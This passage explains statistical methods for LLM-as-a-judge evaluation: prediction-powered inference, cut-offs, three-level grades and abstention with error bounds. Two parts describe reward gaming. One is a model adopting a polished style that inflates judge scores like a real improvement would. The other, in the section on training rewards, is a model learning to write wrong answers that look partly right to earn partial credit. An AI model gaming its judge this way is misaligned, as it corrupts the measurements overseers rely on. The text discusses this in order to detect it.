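The more strongly the judge's verdicts correlate with the true labels, the fewer labels PPI++ needs. With an unlimited supply of verdicts, each label used in PPI++ adds as much precision as 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used alone, where ρ is that correlation. In the thousand-answer example, ρ² is 0.41 at τ = 4, so 100 labels with PPI++ would estimate the pass rate about as precisely as 170 labels alone.

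A similar rule applies to comparisons between two systems. Each input gives a difference between the two systems' human scores and a difference between their judge scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between these two differences. With a correlation of 0.6, a researcher needs about 36% fewer labels. A correlation of −0.6 saves just as many, because λ can be negative.

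In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) asked how large the saving can be when the evaluated model is at least as good as the judge. They first showed that raw verdicts can mislead badly in this case, using Llama 3 70B's answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, as the answer key for ten leading models. Llama was right on 79% of the questions, but the resulting ranking was very different from the true one.

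A fairly accurate judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and passes only answers that match its own. Models A and B both get those 80 right, and of the other 20, A gets 10 right and B gets 15. B is therefore more accurate, at 95% to A's 90%. But on those 20 questions the judge fails every correct answer and passes every incorrect one, so A's pass rate is 90% and B's is 85%.

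High agreement with the truth therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate pass rate. If a judge's verdicts are right 84% of the time, the pass rate can still be off by up to 16 points in either direction. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and Dorner and colleagues calculate that, without further assumptions, a judge would have to be right more than 99% of the time on every model to rank them reliably.

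Prediction-powered inference can remove this bias, but a theorem limits how many labels it saves. If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers, then ρ², the squared correlation between the verdicts and the true labels, is at most 0.5. An unbiased method can then at most double the effective number of labels. For example, if a model gets 90% of answers right, a judge that passes every answer is also right 90% of the time, so a judge that does no better can't add much information.

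In their experiments, the best possible saving on MMLU and MT-Bench stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Graded scores helped here too. Every saving increased when they used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each answer instead of its verdict. The saving slightly exceeded a factor of two for Llama 3 70B but stayed below it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was stronger than the judge. The theorem's version for graded scores has the same limit but covers only PPI.

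The limit depends more on its assumptions than on the age of these models. It applies to labels chosen at random, and it fails if judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could make each label worth up to four. In these MMLU tests, the judge had to answer the questions itself. A judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether two answers agree, which is usually much easier, so the saving on objective tasks may well be larger than a factor of two.

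## Asking for a verdict, keeping the grades, or abstaining

Most of the methods so far need someone to choose a cut-off or correct for a bad one. Researchers can avoid this in three ways. They can ask the judge for a verdict directly, keep the grades without converting them to verdicts, or let the judge abstain on answers it is unsure about.

### Asking for the verdict directly

Direct verdicts can be very accurate when the answers are short and the judge has the reference answer. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tests language models on mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam. The judge, GPT-5, receives a model's response and the reference answer, and replies only "Correct" or "Incorrect". It has to ignore the reasoning and check whether the two final answers are equivalent, as 1/2 and 0.5 are.

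Park and colleagues checked the judge on 227 problems with whole-number answers, using a program that extracts the final number from a response and compares it with the reference. The program found a number in 70,431 of 95,072 responses, and on those it agreed with the judge 99.31% of the time. The judge passed 351 responses that the program failed and failed 132 that the program passed, so their pass rates differ by 0.3 percentage points.

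The judge is probably even more accurate than this, because most of its 483 disagreements with the program occurred where the program had to guess which number was the final answer. The two disagreed on only 20 of the 44,982 responses that put the answer in a box or contained only the answer.

The check has gaps, though. The program found no answer in 26% of the responses, and those may be the hardest to judge. The check also leaves out the other 112 problems, whose answers are mostly fractions and expressions. A judge is most useful on these problems because simple matching doesn't work on them.

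Difficult questions leave more room for disagreement. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested 60 judges on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions on many subjects. The judges were every combination of ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge saw the reference answer and marked every response as correct or incorrect. On average, 96.5% of a judge's verdicts were right, and the least accurate judge reached 92.7%.

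These figures may be too high. Where at least 90% of the judges agreed, the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth, so a mistake that nearly all the judges made would count as correct. They settled the other 47 answers by hand.

The table shows how often a verdict flipped when only one part of the design changed. All 60 judges agreed on 429 answers, which appear only in the first column of numbers.

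| What changes | All 600 answers | 124 answers with at least 90% agreement | 47 disputed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.1% | 6.2% | 36.5% |
| Prompt | 2.5% | 5.4% | 17.5% |
| Reasoning effort | 2.0% | 4.8% | 13.5% |

Switching to another model flips about 25 of the 600 verdicts, and about 17 of those are on the 47 disputed answers. Some of these flips are probably random.

The judges were about equally accurate with the shortest and longest prompts, but the balance between false accepts and false rejects changed considerably. False accepts made up 81.3% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. For an average judge, which makes about 21 errors, that is roughly 17 false accepts and 4 false rejects with the shortest prompt, and 11 and 10 with the longest. The pass rate would therefore be about two points too high with the shortest prompt and almost exactly right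 with the longest.

### The cut-off inside the prompt

A judge that gives direct verdicts still has a standard for what counts as correct. That standard depends on the prompt's wording and the judge's leniency, so nobody can adjust it by changing a number.

For example, the longest prompt in the 60-judge comparison explains the task in detail, but also tells the judge to check the reasoning behind an answer that matches the reference and to fail the answer for a single critical error. Suppose a reply to the pencil question says that 17 × 24 = 418 and 418 − 8 = 400. The two mistakes cancel out, so the final answer is right. This reply should fail under the long prompt but pass under the one in *KCSAT-ML*. The long prompt may therefore have reduced false accepts partly by changing what counts as correct.

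Other prompts set a lower standard. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) compared ordinary models with versions trained to sound warmer, using questions with verifiable answers. Under its prompt, the judge, GPT-4o, had to mark a reply correct if "ANY part" of it agreed with the reference answer, and incorrect only if it matched a listed wrong answer or directly contradicted the right one. By this rule, "Yorkshire" should pass when the reference answer is "York", because the two don't contradict each other.

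GPT-4o, the judge, agreed with one human rater on 90.2% of a sample of 235 replies and with another on 86.0%. The raters used the same criteria, so this agreement with GPT-4o shows that it applied the criteria fairly well, but not that the criteria were right.

The rule also favours long replies, because they have more parts that could match. The ordinary models wrote longer replies than the warm ones, so the rule could have made the warm models look worse than they were. But when Ibrahim and colleagues controlled for length, warmth training still raised the error rate by 6.99 percentage points, compared with 7.43 without the control.

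Two judges can also apply the same prompt with different strictness. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested compressed language models on financial questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judges, gave the same verdict on 91.6% of 3,000 responses. A human marker agreed with them about equally often, on 91.4% of DeepSeek's verdicts and 90.0% of Claude's. But when they disagreed with the human, DeepSeek tended to be stricter and Claude more lenient. Using Claude instead of DeepSeek for the whole study raised the scores by 4 to 15 points.

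If two judges disagree on 8.4% of a set of responses, their pass rates on that set can differ by at most 8.4 points. For a pass rate to change by 15 points, the judges must have disagreed much more often on some tasks or models than on others.

The study's conclusions held anyway, because they are about differences between scores. Ye and colleagues examined when a compressed model does better if the compression method uses financial examples instead of general text. Every difference that was statistically significant with DeepSeek was still significant with Claude, and in the same direction.

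They chose DeepSeek for the published results partly because they expected its strictness to make the estimated gains conservative, but strictness doesn't guarantee that. A strict judge lowers both scores in a comparison, and the share of a real gain that remains in the estimate depends on Youden's J, which can be high or low for a strict judge.

Graded scores also let researchers try a different cut-off later without running the judge again. With direct verdicts, they have to change the prompt and repeat the grading, though they can still correct the pass rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula or prediction-powered inference, since both work on verdicts.

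### The theoretical case for two levels

*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines when a judge's scores are enough to rank systems correctly without any labelled answers. With two levels, correct and incorrect, the scores are enough if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every system and passes correct answers more often than incorrect ones.

Under the pass-rate formula, a real lead can then shrink but not reverse, so researchers can rank the systems without knowing the judge's error rates. They do need the error rates to work out the accuracies. For example, pass rates of 54% and 48% could come from a perfect judge and true accuracies of 54% and 48%, or from the judge in the thousand-answer example at τ = 4 and true accuracies of 60% and 51%.

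With three or more levels, these assumptions are no longer enough. Suppose each answer's true grade is wrong, partly right or right, which earns no credit, half credit or full credit. In this invented example, a judge grades 100 answers from each of two systems. The first two rows show the judge's grades, and the last two show the true grades if the judge marks a third of the partly right answers as wrong but makes no other mistakes.

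| | Wrong | Partly right | Right | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, as graded | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60% |
| System B, as graded | 22 | 40 | 38 | 58% |
| System A, true grades | 20 | 30 | 50 | 65% |
| System B, true grades | 2 | 60 | 38 | 68% |

A is better if the judge is perfect, but B is better if the judge is too harsh on partly right answers. The grades are the same in both cases, so more answers from the same systems wouldn't show which is better without labels or other information about the judge.

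Vossler and colleagues prove the general result with geometry. On a three-level scale, each system is a point inside a triangle whose corners represent how the judge grades wrong, partly right and right answers. Without labels, the corners are unknown. Many triangles can contain the same points, and the ranking of the systems can depend on which triangle is used.

This problem arises when the true grades have three or more levels. An objective task has only two, correct and incorrect, even if the judge grades answers from 1 to 5. The result for two levels therefore holds at any cut-off where Youden's J is positive. The theorem is a reason to define correctness with two values, but the judge can still use graded scores.

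Real judges may not treat every system alike, and this is why the raw verdicts on biology questions in the previous section put the wrong model ahead. Vossler and colleagues allow for one common case, in which a judge treats its own answers differently. With at least two judges and four systems, the ranking can still be recovered if each judge treats all the other systems alike.

### What a third grade reveals

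Cole argues for keeping at least three grades, because verdicts can hide large changes in a judge's scores. Suppose every score moves away from the cut-off in proportion to its distance from it:

new score = τ + d · (s − τ)

With τ = 70 and d = 1.5, a score of 80 becomes 85 and a score of 60 becomes 55. Cole calls this a stretch. If d is less than 1, the scores move towards the cut-off instead. In both cases, scores above the cut-off stay above it and scores below stay below, so no verdict changes.

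A second cut-off can separate answers that partly meet a criterion from those that fully meet it or don't meet it. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. A score of at least 70 means that the answer fully meets the criterion, a score from 40 up to 70 means that it partly does, and a score below 40 means that it doesn't.

| | Before the stretch | After the stretch |
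|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 60 | 55 |
| Standard deviation | 20 | 30 |
| Fully met | 31% | 31% |
| Partly met | 53% | 38% |
| Not met | 16% | 31% |

The pass rate is 31% both times, but the share in the lowest of the three grades nearly doubles, a change that someone who sees only passes and fails would miss.

For a normal distribution, the pass rate depends only on (mean − τ) / standard deviation. A stretch multiplies the numerator and denominator by d, so the pass rate doesn't change. A second cut-off gives a second equation, and the two equations determine the mean and standard deviation. Cole proves that this also holds when a judge scores several criteria. A stretch can't be detected even from a full record of which criteria passed together, but it can be detected from three grades per criterion.

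If the scores don't follow a normal distribution, a third grade still reveals some changes, but not those within a grade. For instance, an answer that falls from 65 to 45 is "partly met" both times.

To test the idea, Cole trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics problems from MATH, college science problems from SciBench and health conversations from HealthBench. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, judged the answers on seven criteria for MATH and SciBench and four for HealthBench. Cole fitted normal distributions to the grades on MATH and SciBench, then stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, which gave 14 tests.

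All 14 stretches changed the distribution of grades but not the distribution of verdicts. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a statistical test on 1,024 answers detected the change in grades at least 96.5% of the time.

The result for verdicts follows from the mathematics, so it isn't independent evidence. The 96.5% is a best case because the test used exact information about how the grades would look with and without the stretch, which a real monitor would have to estimate. The proof also assumes that the boundaries between grades stay fixed, but Cole's estimates of those boundaries drifted during training by much more than sampling error would explain.

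A change in the grades can also mean that the model has improved. To describe ordinary improvement, Cole assumed that one underlying quality affects all the criteria in fixed proportions. On MATH and SciBench, this assumption predicted the grades better than assuming no change, though not perfectly. On HealthBench, it did worse than assuming no change. Cole suggests that the clinical tasks may be so varied that the criteria improve separately. The proof about stretches doesn't depend on the fixed-proportions assumption, but without a good description of ordinary improvement, it is hard to tell whether a change in the grades is suspicious.

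Some changes stay hidden no matter how many grades there are. If a model learns a confident, polished style that raises its score on every criterion by exactly as much as a real improvement would, its scores will be the same as those of a better model. Cole constructed such a case from the MATH data, in which two hypothetical models had identical distributions across all 2,187 possible combinations of grades, even though their implied accuracies differed by 18 percentage points.

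Four searches of real answers found no natural example, so this may be rare in practice. On an objective task, people can also catch the problem by checking a sample of answers against the reference. Cole deliberately kept the right answers out of the training and the analysis of the grades.

### Verdicts as training rewards

Hidden changes matter more when a judge's verdicts are used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, the judge gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. If the reward counts only fully met criteria, an answer that partly meets a criterion gets no more reward than one that doesn't meet it at all. Training can then shift the model's answers between "not met" and "partly met", in either direction, without changing the reward.

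Cole recommends assigning the three grades rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and checking any gains with evidence from outside the judge. The experiments didn't test whether a model trained on three grades is better than one trained on two.

If a wrong answer on an objective task can earn half the reward, the model may learn to write wrong answers that look partly right. Judges in *RealMath-Eval* often gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there, and training could teach a model to exploit this. When software or a reference answer can show whether the final answer is right, basing most of the reward on that check is probably safer.

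Cole's advice is compatible with the case for two levels, because the two papers answer different questions. Vossler and colleagues ask whether a judge's scores can rank several systems without labels, and Cole asks whether the scores can show that one system has changed. A researcher who stores the grades can do both, because a cut-off can turn them into verdicts later, and that conversion can't be reversed. Stored grades also allow comparisons that need no cut-off, using measures such as the rank-calibration error.

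### Letting the judge abstain

Judging is harder without a reference answer, because the judge must recall or find the right answer itself. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lets such a judge withhold its verdict when its confidence is too low, and uses labelled answers to set the threshold.

The judge replies "True" or "False", and the software reads the probability that it gave to each. If x is the probability of "True" and these are the only two options, the judge's uncertainty is the entropy:

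U = −x · ln(x) − (1 − x) · ln(1 − x)

U is about 0.06 when x is 0.99 or 0.01, and 0.67 when x is 0.6. The judge gives a verdict only if U is at most a limit t. This works like two cut-offs on x. The answer passes if x is near 1 and fails if x is near 0, and the judge abstains in between.

To choose t, the user first decides what share of the verdicts may be wrong, for example 10%. Suppose that at one value of t, the judge rules on 200 labelled answers and gets 12 wrong. The observed error rate is 6%, but the true rate could be higher. The method therefore calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the highest true error rate that would produce 12 or fewer errors at least 5% of the time. Here the bound is about 9.6%, which is below the 10% limit, so this value of t is acceptable.

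A looser limit might allow 250 verdicts, 20 of them wrong. The observed error rate of 8% is still below 10%, but the upper bound is about 11.4%, so the user can't choose this limit.

Strict targets require many labels. Even if the judge makes no mistakes, it takes 29 labelled verdicts to bring the upper bound on its error rate below 10%, and 59 to bring it below 5%.

Before the judge abstains, the software searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. The new verdict has its own limit on uncertainty. If its uncertainty is above that limit, the judge abstains, and a person can take over.

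The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the error rate among the verdicts is no higher than the target. It holds for any pair of limits the user fixes in advance, if the new answers come from the same source as the labelled ones. But the method tries many pairs and keeps the one that gives the most verdicts, and that pair may have done well partly by luck.

Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that divides the 5% by the number of pairs tried. Their calibration sets have 1,000 answers, so there could be up to a million pairs. With a million pairs, a 10% target would require 160 error-free verdicts instead of 29.

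### How often the judge gives a verdict

The experiments used 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, with answers from two models. Four fairly small judges (4 to 14 billion parameters) graded the answers. The researchers repeatedly split the answers in half at random, fitted the limits on one half and tested them on the other.

The error rate, averaged over 100 splits, was at or below the target for every combination of judge, answering model and dataset. This average was often close to the target, and the error rate typically varied by one or two points between splits, so some splits probably exceeded the target.

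The table shows the share of answers on which the largest judge, Qwen3-14B, gave a verdict.

| Dataset | Answers from | Errors up to 10% | Errors up to 20% | Errors up to 20%, no web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | 78% | 100% | 87% |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 46% | 100% | 84% |
| PopQA | Qwen3-8B | 89% | 100% | 15% |
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 4% | 77% | 15% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 86% | 35% |
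| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 7% | 53% | 24% |
| Natural Questions | Qwen3-8B | 5% | 81% | 14% |
| Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-70B | 5% | 51% | 12% |

Web search helps a lot on every dataset except TriviaQA, where the judge is already confident about most answers. But many of the high figures depend on accepting an error rate of 20%. With a target of 5%, no judge gave verdicts on more than 21% of the answers in any dataset. Where the judge rules on every answer, the limits have no effect because its overall error rate is already below the target.

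A weak judge can meet the same target as a strong one by abstaining more often. With a 20% target, the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, ruled on only 14% of Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, while the other three judges ruled on more than 80%.

Search results change over time, so Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA about three months later. Fewer than half of the pages were the same, but the old limits still kept the average error rate below the target. This test reused the same questions and answers, so it doesn't show whether the limits would work for a new subject or a new model.

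The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels. In the main experiments, the labels came from another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which compared each answer with the reference. If that model mislabeled 4% of the answers that received a verdict, a measured error rate of 10% could mean a true rate from 6% to 14%.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The target applies to the average error rate over all verdicts. If it is 10%, the most confident verdicts could be wrong 2% of the time and the least confident 40% of the time. The cost rule for passing an answer applies to each answer separately, so it could reject some verdicts that this method allows.

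The target also combines false accepts and false rejects. If 70 of a judge's 700 verdicts are wrong, all 70 could be false accepts. A pharmacy that cares mainly about wrong answers reaching patients would need to calculate the upper bound for the passed answers alone.

Abstaining can also distort the pass rate. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the judge abstains on 300 answers, of which 90 are correct. The other 700 include 510 correct answers. Even if the judge makes no mistakes on those 700, its pass rate is 73%, compared with a true accuracy of 60%, because wrong answers are more common among the answers it skipped than among those it judged.

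To estimate the accuracy of the whole set, someone has to label the skipped answers, or at least a random sample of them. In this example, they would find that 30% of the skipped answers are correct. The overall accuracy is then 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 30%, which is 60%.

When the judge has a reference answer, people may have few answers left to check. Vaugrante and Hagendorff accepted the verdicts on which their judges largely agreed and had to settle only 47 of the 600 answers by hand. Unlike Badshah and colleagues, however, they didn't use independent labels to measure how often the accepted verdicts were wrong.
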